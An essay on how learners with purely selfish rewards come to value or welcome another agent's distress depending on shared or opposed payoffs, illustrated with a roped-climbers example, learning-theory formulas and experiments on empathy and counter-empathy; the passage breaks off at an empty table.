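# Reward structures in which another agent's distress predicts one's own loss

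## How a learner comes to value a sign of another's distress

Two climbers, Ruth and Tomas, cross a steep snow slope tied to the same rope, which is not anchored to the mountain. When Tomas slips he cries out, and about a second later the rope jerks Ruth off her feet. After a few such falls, Ruth tenses when she hears the cry, before the rope moves. She would learn this response whether she loved Tomas or disliked him, because his cry predicts her own fall.

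An animal, person or computer program with no stake in anyone's welfare but its own can learn to treat another's distress as bad if that distress reliably precedes a loss of its own. Psychologists have looked for this effect in rats and people, and AI researchers have built simulated agents whose rewards depend on one another's fortunes. Whether the effect appears and lasts depends a good deal on who gains and who loses when someone gets hurt, and on how long the same parties' fortunes stay linked.

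A *distress cue* is any observable sign that another agent is in pain, afraid, in need or displeased, where an agent is anything that acts and learns. Tomas's cry, a grimace and an angry message to a chatbot are all distress cues. *Vicarious negative value* is the negative value a learner attaches to another's distress. Both terms rely on a technical sense of "value", which learning researchers distinguish from reward.

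### Reward, value and prediction error

*Primary reward* is the signal that makes an event good or bad for a learner. In animals, evolution has fixed it so that injury hurts and food tastes good when they are hungry. In an artificial agent, a designer fixes it, usually with a formula that assigns a number to each event. A *learned value* is an estimate of the future reward that follows a situation or cue, and unlike primary reward, it changes with experience. Ruth's fall is bad for her because human bodies register injury as pain. A man's shout doesn't injure her, so any badness it has for her comes from what has followed such shouts before. She acts on this learned value because she can still drive her axe into the snow when she hears the shout, but has few choices left once she is falling.

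The best-known account of how such estimates form is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which dates from the 1970s and came out of research on conditioning in animals. For a single cue it comes to one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the learner's current estimate of the reward that follows the cue, and r is the reward that follows this time, which is negative for a loss and zero if nothing happens. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old V. The difference in brackets, r − V, is the *prediction error*, the actual reward minus the reward the learner expected.

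Suppose that Ruth loses 10 units with each fall, that α is 0.2, and that the cry's value V starts at 0. The first cry and fall produce an error of −10, which moves V to −2. The second produces an error of −8 and moves V to −3.6. Each fall moves V a fifth of the remaining distance to −10, so after n falls V is −10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), or about −8.9 after ten. If only half of Tomas's cries precede a fall, V eventually fluctuates around −5, the average loss per cry.

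Researchers use the same arithmetic on real fear. For *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, they fitted the rule to people's skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, while the participants learned from experience which cues came before an electric shock. The pairings reversed several times, so the participants had to unlearn as well as learn. (In that version r is 1 for a shock and 0 for none, and V counts upwards towards an expected shock.)

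Because the error drives the learning, a learner learns nothing from an outcome it already expects. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes how this leads to blocking when cues arrive together. Once one cue predicts the outcome, little error remains for learning about another. If Ruth already knows that a certain scrape of boots on ice comes before every fall, a cry that always accompanies the scrape will gain little value of its own. An earlier event can also take on the value of a later one. Fuller methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward, replace r with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. Under that rule, the cry first takes on the negative value of the fall, and then so do Tomas's tired, careless steps a minute earlier.

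*Extinction* is the decline of a learned response or value when the predicted outcome stops following the cue. Ruth and Tomas reach flat ground and untie. Tomas still cries out now and then, when he turns an ankle, but Ruth stays on her feet, so r is 0 and the error is positive. V rises from −8.9 to −7.1 after one harmless cry and to about −1 after ten. V need not rise as fast as it fell. The modelling in *KChIP4a is a Biophysical Amplifier of Inhibition in Atypical Dopamine Neurons* used one learning rate for outcomes better than expected and another for outcomes worse than expected. A learner with a low rate for better outcomes and a high rate for worse ones would learn the danger in a handful of falls and need dozens of harmless cries to unlearn it.

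The simple rule wrongly treats extinction as erasure. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls that assumption widely discredited and reports that an extinguished response can come back after time passes, after a new encounter with the bad outcome alone, or on return to the place where the learning happened. Because of this last effect, called renewal, *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* describes extinction as partly learning to hold back a response in a particular setting. Ruth may not react to Tomas's cries all summer in the valley, then tense at the first one when they are back on the slope.

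### Recognising, sharing and wanting to relieve

Some people would say that Ruth empathises with Tomas and others would say that she plainly does not, partly because they use the word differently. In *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, Weisz and Cikara distinguish perspective-taking (working out what another person thinks and feels), experience sharing (feeling something like it oneself) and empathic concern (wanting to relieve the other's suffering or promote their well-being). A parent whose daughter has fought with a friend will probably do all three at once. If the daughter is crying because she cannot have a second bowl of ice cream, the parent understands why she is upset and wants to cheer her up, but hardly shares the grief.

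Specialists use the word "empathy" for different responses to another's emotion. Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, observes that researchers who study how people understand minds tend to count recognizing the emotion as enough, whatever the observer then feels, while those who value empathy as a moral force tend to mean compassion. She reports that most neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers require the other's emotion to cause the same emotion in the observer, as when another's sadness makes the observer sad.

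The components of empathy can occur separately. People with psychopathy can often read others' states well but share them little. In a mock negotiation that Weisz and Cikara review, taking the other side's perspective improved a negotiator's results, while empathic concern worsened them. Sharing a feeling does not guarantee help, because it can turn into personal distress, a discomfort centred on oneself that people sometimes relieve by getting away from the sufferer.

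Ruth recognises that something is wrong with Tomas, at least in the limited sense that she reacts to his cry. Her feeling need not match his. A shout of pure annoyance would frighten her just as much if falls followed it. She also has a motive to act, but only to avoid falling herself. She could do that by kicking better steps for Tomas or by untying the rope. Vicarious negative value can therefore equally lead a learner to help another agent, without shared feeling or goodwill, or to desert them.

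### Resemblance and prediction

A distress cue might acquire its negative value because it resembles the learner's own distress. Beren Millidge proposed a version of this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). No brain can try out every situation, so it has to learn a general way to predict reward from its internal description of a situation. If its descriptions of "I am in pain" and "he is in pain" largely overlap, some of the negative value of the first will transfer to the second, even in a creature whose primary reward concerns only itself.

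Heyes offers a more concrete source of resemblance. A baby that cries from hunger or pain also hears itself cry, and so learns to associate the sound with the feeling. This is *auto-conditioning*, learning what a distress sign means by producing it oneself while suffering harm. In the first three days of life, babies cry more on hearing another newborn cry than on hearing equally loud white noise, synthesised crying or the cries of an infant chimpanzee. Many psychologists have taken this as a sign of inborn empathy. Heyes points out that newborns also respond more to newborns' cries than to those of older infants, which sound less like their own, and an inborn response to distress should not be so selective. Some evidence suggests that a baby's own recorded cry has the strongest effect, though one study found the reverse. Heyes attributes that result to the babies having heard their own recordings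 half a minute before the test, which made the other cries newer to them.

Whether resemblance alone can sustain a negative value is disputed, because experience may correct it. Steven Byrnes (2024) argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that the learner soon discovers that another person's pain does not cause their own. In the update rule, r is 0 each time Tomas bruises a hand and Ruth does not, so any negative value that carried over from her own pain to his shrinks toward 0.

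The cue can also gain negative value because it predicts a loss to the learner, as it does on the rope. This requires no resemblance, so Ruth could learn in the same way to dread a creaking anchor or the cry of an animal quite unlike her. The cue can also be an abstract state rather than a particular sound or face. In Zhang and Hackel's *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, people learn that another person's happiness, as an abstract state, predicts their own reward. This kind of value lasts as long as the prediction holds, because each loss confirms the estimate. How strong the value becomes, and whether it is negative at all, depends on *contingency*, meaning how much more likely the learner's own loss is when the cue is present than when it is absent.

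One reader commenting on *Against empathy-by-default* considered very social species, in which individuals, especially the young, can seldom look after themselves alone. The reader suggested that in such species the well-being of others may predict one's own so often that concern for them requires no special brain circuitry. The reader allowed that some inborn tendency, such as pleasure in smiles or an instinct for infant care, was probably necessary to get such an environment started. The suggestion still attributes to the environment much of what other theories attribute to instinct.

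In real cases, another's distress both resembles the learner's own and predicts it. When two animals startle at the same crash, for example, each sees the other's fright while feeling its own. Heyes counts such shared events among the main sources of emotional matching.

### A predicted loss and a built-in penalty

Ruth could also mind Tomas's distress for a reason that has nothing to do with falling. Her primary reward might itself count his suffering as bad. Two formulas show the difference:

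- Predicted loss: r = own outcome
- Built-in penalty: r = own outcome − w × d

In the second formula, d is the amount of distress that the learner detects in the other, and w is a fixed weight. The formula is an example of a *socially weighted reward*, which is an agent's own reward plus a weighted term for another agent's reward or state. Here the weight is negative because distress lowers the total. Suppose the penalty lowers Ruth's reward by 3 units for each cry. While the climbers are roped together and a fall follows every cry, the value of the cry approaches −13, instead of −10 without the penalty. After they untie, it rises towards −3 and stays there, whereas it would return towards 0 without the penalty.

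Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, believes that people have a penalty of this sort. He calls it "Sympathy Reward" and traces it to a hypothesised circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old parts of the brain that regulate basic drives. In his account, a learned desire lasts only while it captures a real pattern in the reward function, so a lasting concern for a friend's pain needs a reward signal that responds to that pain. He argues that genes might build a detector for the sight of a large spider but not for the knowledge that one is somewhere behind the sofa. If only the sight brought punishment, shutting one's eyes would cure the fear. He therefore proposes that the brain generalises from sight to knowledge before it issues the reward signal, so that believing that a distant friend is suffering is enough to produce a real penalty. The circuit remains a conjecture, but any built-in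 penalty does require a way for the reward system to detect the other's distress.

The two arrangements also differ in how a learner can escape the unpleasantness. If Ruth fears only the fall, covering her ears doesn't help. She might try it once, since the cry has become unpleasant, but falls will then follow silence, and silence will become unpleasant too. Untying solves her problem completely. Under a built-in penalty, she would still think about Tomas's suffering after untying, and looking away would bring relief. Byrnes considers this a serious defect of sympathy, because the same penalty that moves people to help also moves them to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or is really fine. He thinks it needs explaining why anyone attends to a suffering friend at all, and suggests that people do so partly because they enjoy imagining how admirable their compassion looks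 to others.

While Ruth and Tomas are roped together, her behavior will not show which formula she has, because either one will make her watch his footing and call a rest when he tires. An observer needs to see many occasions on which Tomas suffers and Ruth loses nothing, because a learned value takes time to fade. If she still winces at the first or third cry that is harmless to her, that is not evidence of a built-in penalty.

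## When a distress cue gains value, has none or changes sign

Ruth sometimes falls when Tomas has made no sound, because she slips herself or because he goes down too fast to shout. How much his cry should worry her therefore depends on its contingency with her losses, which is the difference between two chances:

contingency = P(own loss | distress) − P(own loss | no distress)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". If the two probabilities are equal, Ruth learns nothing about her own prospects from a cry, even if many cries have come just before a fall.

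Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, tested whether rats respond to this difference or only to the number of times two events occur together. Hungry rats first learned to press a bar for food. Rescorla then removed the bar and exposed them to two-minute tones and half-second electric shocks. One group received shocks at random moments, a few of them during tones. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell outside tones, so on average both groups received the same number of shocks during tones. When Rescorla returned the bar, the tone sharply reduced pressing in the second group but hardly affected it in the first. A third group, which received as few shocks as the second but at random moments, did not fear the tone either.

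A larger experiment, with 80 rats, varied the probability of shock both during the tone and outside it. Some rats had a 0.1 chance of shock in each two minutes of tone and no chance at other times. They feared the tone more than rats with a 0.4 chance at all times, even though the second group received far more shocks during the tone. At any given probability of shock during the tone, rats that received more shocks outside it feared the tone less.

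Contingency can also be negative. In an earlier experiment that Rescorla describes, dogs received shocks only when a signal was absent, and the signal later reduced their fear. According to Eelen's chapter *Classical Conditioning* (2018, first published in Dutch in 1980), an animal behaves anxiously when a signal raises the chance of shock and fairly calmly when the signal lowers it. When the signal makes no difference, the animal shows no special reaction to it and comes to fear the whole setting instead.

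### A partner, a stranger and a rival

Suppose Ruth loses 10 units if she falls or has to spend a freezing night in the open. While she and Tomas share a rope, her chance of a loss is 0.6 when he is in distress and 0.1 when he is calm. A stranger on a separate route has no effect on her, so her chance of a loss is the same whether the stranger is distressed or calm, say 0.3. The third climber is a rival for the only sheltered ledge on the mountain. He gets there first one time in five when he is climbing well, which leaves Ruth in the open for the night, but he never gets there first when he is in trouble.

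| Other climber | Chance of loss, other distressed | Chance of loss, other calm | Contingency | Value when distressed | Value when calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roped partner | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −6 | −1 |
| Stranger | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −2 |

The partner's distress leaves Ruth 5 units worse off than his calm does, the stranger's makes no difference, and the rival's leaves her 2 units better off. Each difference is the contingency multiplied by −10. A learner with no feelings about anyone would come to dislike the partner's distress, ignore the stranger's and welcome the rival's. Welcoming it is a form of counter-empathy, a response opposite in sign to the other's state. Here it is relief, because the rival's sprained ankle gives Ruth nothing and only spares her a loss she had reason to expect. If she also gained his food, his distress would have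 a value above zero.

Ruth could learn all this without keeping a tally of cries and falls. The one-cue rule in the previous section would not be enough, because it learns the average outcome after a cue and would give the stranger's cry a value of −3. The full Rescorla–Wagner model avoids this by making all the cues present at one moment share a single prediction error, which *How common is a common error term?* identifies as the model's distinctive feature. For a cry on the mountain, the rule becomes:

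V(cry) ← V(cry) + α(r − [V(cry) + V(mountain)])

The mountain is a constant cue, and the same error updates its value. When nobody cries, the mountain is the only cue for Ruth's losses, so in the partner's case its value settles around −1 and the cry takes the remaining −5. With the stranger, the mountain takes the whole −3 and the cry ends up at 0, which fits Eelen's observation that animals come to fear the setting. With the rival, the mountain ends up at −2 and the cry at +2. The rival's cry gains a positive value even though the best outcome that ever follows it is the absence of a loss.

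### When another signal already predicts the loss

A cry may gain no value even when it perfectly predicts a loss, because another cue may already predict that loss. This effect is called blocking, and the shared error accounts for it. Suppose Ruth already knows the scrape of boots, and the scrape is worth −10. When a cry first accompanies it, the error is −10 − (−10 + 0) = 0, so the cry's value stays at 0. Eelen describes a procedure by the psychologist Leon Kamin in which an animal first learns that a light comes before a shock. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and shocks follow the pair. The sound now predicts the shock perfectly, but the animal does not respond when it later hears the sound alone.

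Cues also compete when both are new, an effect called overshadowing. If the scrape and the cry always occur together and are equally noticeable, each ends at −5 in the model. If Ruth learns about the scrape twice as fast as about the cry, the scrape ends near −6.7 and the cry near −3.3. Eelen reports that in practice often only one of two such signals becomes a warning. A soft groan heard with a loud crack of ice could therefore acquire very little value.

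How much value a signal gains also depends on what follows when the signal paired with it appears alone. Eelen describes an experiment in which three groups of animals received the same number of shocks after signals A and B together. One group also received B alone without a shock, which made A the better predictor, and this group responded to A most strongly. Another group also received shocks after B alone and responded to A least. On the slope, the cry would become more important to Ruth if she heard a few scrapes with no cry or fall after them, and less important if a few scrapes led to falls without a cry.

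What matters is therefore how much the distress adds to everything else the learner can detect:

added contingency = P(own loss | distress, other signals) − P(own loss | no distress, same other signals)

Shared fate, an arrangement in which the same events harm or benefit both agents, may not produce concern in a learner that can already predict its own losses well, because that learner has less to learn from another agent's distress. Suppose Ruth carried a device that beeped before every fall and had learned to trust it. Her safety would depend on Tomas as much as ever, but his cries would not improve her predictions, so she would have no reason to learn to dislike them.

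Past experience can also slow learning. Animals that have often met a signal with nothing following it are slow to learn when it later begins to predict a shock, an effect called latent inhibition. According to Eelen, the animal may have stopped noticing the signal, or it may have learned that the signal is irrelevant. Someone who has listened to a colleague complain for years without consequence might be similarly slow to learn when the complaints begin to predict a loss of their own.

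### Which partner, and where

Suppose half the cries Ruth hears come from Tomas, who is on her rope, and half from a stranger nearby whose falls don't affect her. A loss follows 60 percent of Tomas's cries and 10 percent of the stranger's. Her chance of a loss when nobody cries is also 10 percent. If she can't tell the voices apart, a loss follows 35 percent of the cries she hears, so any cry is worth −3.5. If she can, Tomas's cries are worth −6 and the stranger's are worth −1, the same as silence.

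Learning to respond differently to similar cues is called discrimination, and a learner can also discriminate between places and times. Tomas's cry can predict a loss for Ruth when they are roped together but not when they are in the valley. The cue Ruth learns about is then a combination, such as "Tomas, in distress, while we are roped together".

Vicarious negative value is therefore broad only if the learner fails to tell cases apart or if the link holds across many partners. An agent that perceives more can have narrower concern, because it can tell whose misfortune will lead to its own loss. People do make some such distinctions. Richins, Barreto and colleagues (2018) found in *Empathic Responses Are Reduced to Competitive but Not Non-Competitive Outgroups* that empathy towards members of other groups was weaker only when those groups were competitors. However, weaker empathy is not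 the same as pleasure at another's distress, and a difference between groups does not by itself show that people learned it from their own gains and losses.

### Helping or getting away

However much Ruth dreads Tomas's cry, it does not follow that she will help him. When he cries on the rope she expects −6 if she does nothing. Suppose that cutting better steps for him costs her 2 units of effort and lowers her risk of a fall from 0.6 to 0.1. She then expects −2 − 1, or −3, so helping pays. In general:

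helping pays when (size of loss × reduction in own risk) > cost of helping

Here the left side is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the effort of taking the steps is 2. If the steps lowered her risk by less than 0.2, she would do better not to take them.

Now suppose they are not roped, and stones are falling from a cliff above them. The stones reach Tomas first and he cries out, and in six cases out of ten they hit Ruth a moment later. When he is quiet, her risk is again 0.1. The contingency is still +0.5 and his cry is still worth −6, but bandaging his arm doesn't reduce her risk from the stones. If she spends 2 units bandaging it, she expects −2 − 6, or −8. If she spends the same 2 units getting under an overhang, which cuts her risk to 0.1, she expects −3.

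Ruth could not tell these two situations apart by counting cries and losses, because the counts would be the same. She needs to know why his distress precedes her loss, or to have tried both helping and leaving and seen what happened. Relieving his trouble protects her if it causes hers, but if a common danger causes both, she is better off leaving.

Roped partners have a selfish reason to look after each other only while separating would be worse for them than helping, as it usually is halfway up a mountain. If Ruth could lose 1 unit by untying and so lower her risk to 0.1, she would expect −2, which is better than the −3 from helping.

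While the rival is climbing well, Ruth expects −2. If hiding his boots loses her 1 unit but reliably keeps him off the ledge, she expects −1. A negative contingency can therefore give her a reason to cause distress as well as to welcome it, provided that what harms him also protects her.

### Reactions and learned actions

Reacting to a cue and learning what to do about it are different processes. *Safety Signals Enable Single-Session Active Avoidance Paradigm and Expose Threat Generalization* used the same tone for both in mice. In the conditioning trial, a foot shock followed a 15-second tone whatever the mouse did, so the mouse could learn that the tone predicted a shock but not how to prevent it. In the avoidance training, the mouse could also learn to end the tone and prevent the shock by crossing into the next chamber while the tone played.

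Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, distinguish three systems that could produce helping behavior. A Pavlovian system produces inborn reactions, such as approach or withdrawal, to important events and to the cues that predict them. A habitual system repeats actions that have worked before in similar situations. A goal-directed system predicts the outcome of each action.

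Pavlovian reactions can persist when they do harm. In one procedure that Gęsiarz and Crockett describe, animals learn that a signal comes before food and begin to approach the signal. The experimenter then delivers food only if they stay away from it, but they keep approaching for thousands of trials and get nothing. Cues for losses, by contrast, tend to slow approach and speed withdrawal. Ruth's dread of the cry could therefore make her draw back from Tomas when going to him would keep her safe.

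Ruth can form a habit of helping only after times when she helped and the danger passed. But a habit system strengthens whatever action removed the unpleasantness, and walking away from a crying person removes it too. A goal-directed learner could choose to help the first time if she understood how the rope connected his fall to hers.

People often help a sufferer even when they could easily leave and lose nothing by it, which prediction of a loss does not readily explain. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that for someone who feels concern, signs of need set off an inborn urge to approach, and they speculate that this urge may be an extension of parental care. They doubt that habit explains such help, because it depends on what the person feels at the time, and habits are insensitive to changes in motivation. If they are right, some helping does not depend on the contingencies in this section.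 However, someone might also help a stranger for the sake of reputation, which a goal-directed system could take into account.

### Correspondence of outcomes

Social psychologists have long classified relationships by whether people gain and lose together. In 1949 Morton Deutsch contrasted cooperative goals, which people reach together or not at all, with competitive goals, which one person can reach only if others fail. In *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, Deutsch (1999) recalls that the work began soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, with his concern about how members of the new United Nations Security Council would treat one another. He developed this concern into a theory he hoped would apply to individuals, groups and nations.

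In 1978 John Thibaut and Harold Kelley published an account of interdependence theory, which analyses relationships by how each person's choices affect both people's outcomes. One of its measures is *correspondence of outcomes*, the degree to which what is good for one person is also good for the other. *Fostering Attachment Security* gives the example of a couple who both love hiking and spend their holiday in the mountains. Partners with different tastes can also have corresponding interests, as when one prefers cooking and the other prefers washing up.

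Kelley and Thibaut's index runs from −1, for completely opposed outcomes, to +1, for completely shared ones. For two people, A and B, with two options each, it is:

correspondence = 2 × (own_A × other_B + own_B × other_A + joint_A × joint_B) ÷ (sum of the squares of all six terms)

Here own_A is how much A's choice matters to A, and other_B is how much that choice matters to B. Their product is positive when a choice that benefits A also benefits B, and negative when it harms B. The joint terms cover outcomes that depend on the combination of choices, such as when two people need to turn up at the same time.

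Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, apply the index to a sales manager and a credit manager who each decide whether to approve an order. When the customer is reliable, both want the order approved. Each manager's own choice is worth 6 to that manager, and the other's approval is worth 3. There are no joint terms, so the index is 2 × (6 × 3 + 6 × 3) ÷ (36 + 36 + 9 + 9), or +0.8. When the customer is doubtful, the sales manager still wants approval, but the credit manager wants a refusal. The 3s become −3s, so the index is −0.8.

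The managers depend on each other equally in the two cases, each scoring 0.2 on Victor and Blackburn's separate index of dependence, which runs from 0 to 1. Victor and Blackburn use the contrast between the cases to reject the idea that conflict simply grows with interdependence. Greater dependence makes another person's fortunes matter more to one's own, and correspondence determines whether that person's gain is one's own gain or loss.

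The index can be turned into the value of a distress cue. Suppose all four combinations of choices are equally common and the credit manager complains whenever his outcome is below his average. With reliable customers, the sales manager's outcome averages 3 when the credit manager complains and 6 when he is silent. With doubtful customers, these averages are reversed. If the sales manager cared only about her own outcomes, she would learn to dislike his complaints about orders from reliable customers and welcome his complaints about orders from doubtful ones.

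Correspondence and contingency can still differ, because the index counts only how people's choices affect each other. The two climbers under the falling stones have a correspondence of 0, since neither one's choices affect the other, but Tomas's cry predicts Ruth's injury well. On the rope, their fates are closely linked, but if Tomas never makes a sound, Ruth has no distress cue to learn from.

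Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024) argue in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* that it is hard for people to perceive accurately how their interests are related, and that mistakes about this can start needless conflicts. Ruth may believe that the ledge has room for only one person when two could sleep there. She will then be relieved to hear that the other climber has hurt his ankle. If she always hurries ahead to keep him off the ledge, she will never find out that she would have lost nothing by sharing it.

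## Common and opposed payoffs in experiments on people

Researchers can choose whether one person's misfortune makes another person gain or lose money, then test whether the second person's reactions change accordingly. Some psychologists repeatedly pair another person's state with a gain or loss for the participant, who learns the link from experience. Others explain the rules of a game, then measure how participants react to another player before anyone has won or lost.

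In *Conditioning of Counter-Empathetic Emotional Responses*, Englis, Vaughan and Lanzetta (1982) paired another person's facial expressions with outcomes for the observer. The outcome matched the expression for some observers and was the opposite for others. The opposite pairing led observers to respond counter-empathically.

In *Expectations of Cooperation and Competition and Their Effects on Observers' Vicarious Emotional Responses* (Lanzetta and Englis, 1989), observers received no training and only expected to cooperate or compete with the person they were watching. *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns* (Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2018) cites the result as evidence that people copy another's emotional expressions in a cooperative setting and show opposite expressions in a competitive one.

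The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain the second result, because under that rule a cue's value changes only after an outcome. People who have heard the rules of a game can work out what an opponent's smile means without losing a round. Experiments that rely on instructions can therefore show that payoffs shape reactions to distress, but not that people learned those reactions from losses.

### Learning what another's happiness is worth

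The most direct recent test of such learning is Zhang and Hackel's *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, which reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. Wachtel describes the procedure in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, an article for the researchers' university. Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show the participant's gain or loss. Some participants had outcomes congruent with the character's state, so they gained when the character was happy, while others had incongruent outcomes, so the character's happiness predicted a loss.

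Participants then saw the same character in new scenes. Those who had experienced congruent outcomes reported stronger empathic feelings, even though no rewards were at stake. They also worked harder to earn rewards while they viewed the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants knew the character's tastes and picked digital gift cards for it. Sometimes they lost points if they picked a card the character liked. Those who had experienced congruent outcomes were more likely to choose that card anyway, or they hesitated longer before choosing another. Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful".

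These results suggest that people can attach value to an abstract state, such as the character's happiness, as well as to a visible sign of it, such as a smile. According to the news report *Empathy can be taught through simple reward training*, the character had no voice or facial features, so participants would have had to infer its feelings from what happened to it. Someone who had learned only that a picture of a bike accident comes before a loss would have no reason to mind when the character spilled its lunch, but someone who had learned that the character's unhappiness comes before a loss would mind both events. Attaching value to a state can therefore lead people to mind misfortunes they have never seen before. However, the new scenes involved the same character, so they don't show that participants came to care more about anyone else.

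Whether participants attach value to the character's state or to the character also matters. Suppose participants see equal numbers of happy and unhappy scenes. Under congruent training, they gain one point after each happy scene and lose one after each unhappy scene. Incongruent training reverses this. In both cases the character's presence predicts an average of 0 points, so a general liking for someone who brings rewards would not explain a difference between the groups.

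Other experiments have paired rewards with particular people. *Facial mimicry in its social setting* (Seibt, Mühlberger and colleagues, 2015) describes one in which participants saw four neutral faces while they won or lost. One face accompanied wins on 90 percent of trials and another on 60 percent, and the other two accompanied losses at the same rates. When the faces later smiled, participants' own smiling muscles responded more strongly to those that had been more rewarding. In a ball-tossing game described in *Autistic Traits Moderate the Impact of Reward Learning on Social Behaviour*, the more strongly participants had learned to link a face with reward, the more often they threw the ball to that person. Both results could come from liking the person. Ruth might grow fond of a guide who always brings food, yet learn nothing about what his cries predict.

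Either unselfishness or a learned value could explain why participants sometimes gave up points to please a cartoon character in the gift-card choices. If the character's happiness repeatedly came before gains, participants may still value it somewhat for a while after it stops leading to them. A participant who cared only about points and worked out the consequences of each choice anew would have no reason to give up points for the gift.

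A difference between the congruent and incongruent groups does not show whether congruent training increased concern for the character, incongruent training reduced it, or both. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and rated their feelings accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The effort task and the gifts of points make this explanation less convincing, although participants could have given up a few points just to look kind.

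### Playing with or against someone

Researchers don't have to rely entirely on what people say they feel. They can place electrodes over the muscles that pull the mouth into a smile and draw the eyebrows into a frown, and detect movements too small to see. According to Seibt and colleagues, these reactions begin within half a second of a person seeing a face, usually without the person noticing, so they would be hard to fake to please an experimenter.

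Seibt and colleagues review a study in which women expected to play a dice game with a computer-generated character. In the cooperative version, both players would win if their combined score was high enough. In the competitive version, the player with the higher score would win. In a third version, each player would win by reaching a target, whatever the other scored. Participants would see only their own scores and the character's expressions, so a sad face would mean the character had rolled badly. After an example round, the women just watched happy, sad, angry and neutral faces, which the researchers described as possible reactions to the dice.

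In *Facial mimicry, valence evaluation or emotional reaction?* (Likowski, 2011), women's frown muscles tensed at a sad face when they expected to cooperate. When the women expected to compete, these muscles relaxed, as they usually do in a positive reaction. The muscles also relaxed at an opponent's angry face. The paper attributes these reversed reactions partly to joy, based on a statistical analysis. The women rated their joy on a second viewing of the faces, so the analysis can't establish that the joy came first.

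The women's frown muscles also tensed at sad faces in the third version, where the character's score could not affect them. This character was a stranger in the previous section's sense, so its distress should not matter to a learner that values only its own outcomes. The women may have learned this reaction over years of dealing with other people, or it may be inborn. Opposed payoffs reversed the reaction, but common payoffs did not reliably strengthen it. Seibt and colleagues suggest that women may take a cooperative attitude even without instructions, and they recommend testing men as well.

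Two further studies used no game during the facial measurements. Instead, researchers flashed words such as "partner" or "rival" too briefly for the women taking part to notice. Competitive words eliminated the frown at a sad face in one study and replaced it with relaxation in the other. Because the words were not tied to money and the women did not notice them, they were unlikely to be calculating their winnings or trying to please the experimenter. They may have learned this response through a lifetime of competition, but the studies don't show how it arose.

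A facial movement can also be a message rather than a sign of feeling. Women who expected to cooperate in the dice game smiled slightly at sad faces, which Seibt and colleagues interpret as encouragement. In the analysis, the women's wish for a smooth and harmonious interaction fully accounted for the smiling.

Jie, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Interest Induces Counter-Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses*, set people's interests more sharply against each other. Their 26 students watched someone divide 10 yuan. In one condition, the divider split the money with a second player, and the student only observed. In the other, the divider split it between the student and the second player, so anything the second player lost went to the student. The second player frowned after receiving a small share and smiled after receiving a large one. The students rated how unpleasant each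 kind of split felt, from 0 to 4:

| Second player's share | Student only observes | Student gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 yuan | 3.19 | 0.79 |
| 4 to 6 yuan | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| 8 or 9 yuan | 0.67 | 3.02 |

The ratings reverse almost exactly, but they are weak evidence about empathy because a student who received 9 yuan could enjoy the money and feel nothing about the other player. *Their pain gives us pleasure* (Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues, 2014) defines empathy to exclude reactions to events that affect the observer's own outcomes.

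Jie and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The response 140 to 180 milliseconds after a face appeared did not differ detectably between the two conditions. A later response, which the researchers take as a measure of empathy, was weaker when the students' own money was at stake. This fits the idea that people first register another's expression as usual, and self-interest then changes how they interpret it. With only 26 participants, however, the study could have missed a modest early difference.

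A third signal, which tends to be larger after bad outcomes, was larger when the second player frowned or looked neutral than when they smiled, even when the frown meant more money for the student. Jie and colleagues had said beforehand that this pattern would show that the students initially took the other player's side. But they measured the signal before the amounts appeared, so the students may have been reacting only to the face.

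People show similar reactions when the other player is a machine. Hofree and colleagues had 27 students play 32 dice games with a lifelike android modelled on Albert Einstein, which was sometimes their teammate and sometimes their opponent. It smiled when it won and frowned when it lost, and on half the trials its face was the only sign of who had won. The students smiled more after winning than after losing, whether they learned they had won from a teammate's smile or an opponent's frown. Their frown muscles relaxed less during trials they lost.

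In an earlier study with no game, people had copied the same android's smiles and frowns. A third of the students in the dice study described the android with words like "scary", "creepy" or "weird". It seems unlikely that they were enjoying its suffering when they smiled at its frown, since they had just learned that they had won. The experiment shows how easily people read another's expression as information about themselves, and it raises the possibility that some apparent counter-empathy in games is only pleasure at winning.

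### Rival teams

Cikara and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about misfortunes that had nothing to do with the game. They randomly assigned online participants to one of two teams, the Eagles and the Rattlers, but told them that the assignment was based on a personality questionnaire. The teams solved puzzles for a bonus of about a dollar per person. In the competitive condition, only the first team to finish 100 tasks would get the bonus. In the cooperative condition, everyone would get it once the two teams had finished a combined 200 tasks. In the independent condition, each team could earn its own bonus by finishing 100.

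Participants then read about small events in the lives of members of both teams, such as sitting in gum on a park bench or eating a really good sandwich. They used separate sliders to rate how bad and how good each event made them feel. The table gives the difference between reactions to the two teams as *d*, a standard measure of effect size. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

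| Difference between reactions to own and other team | Competitive | Independent | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
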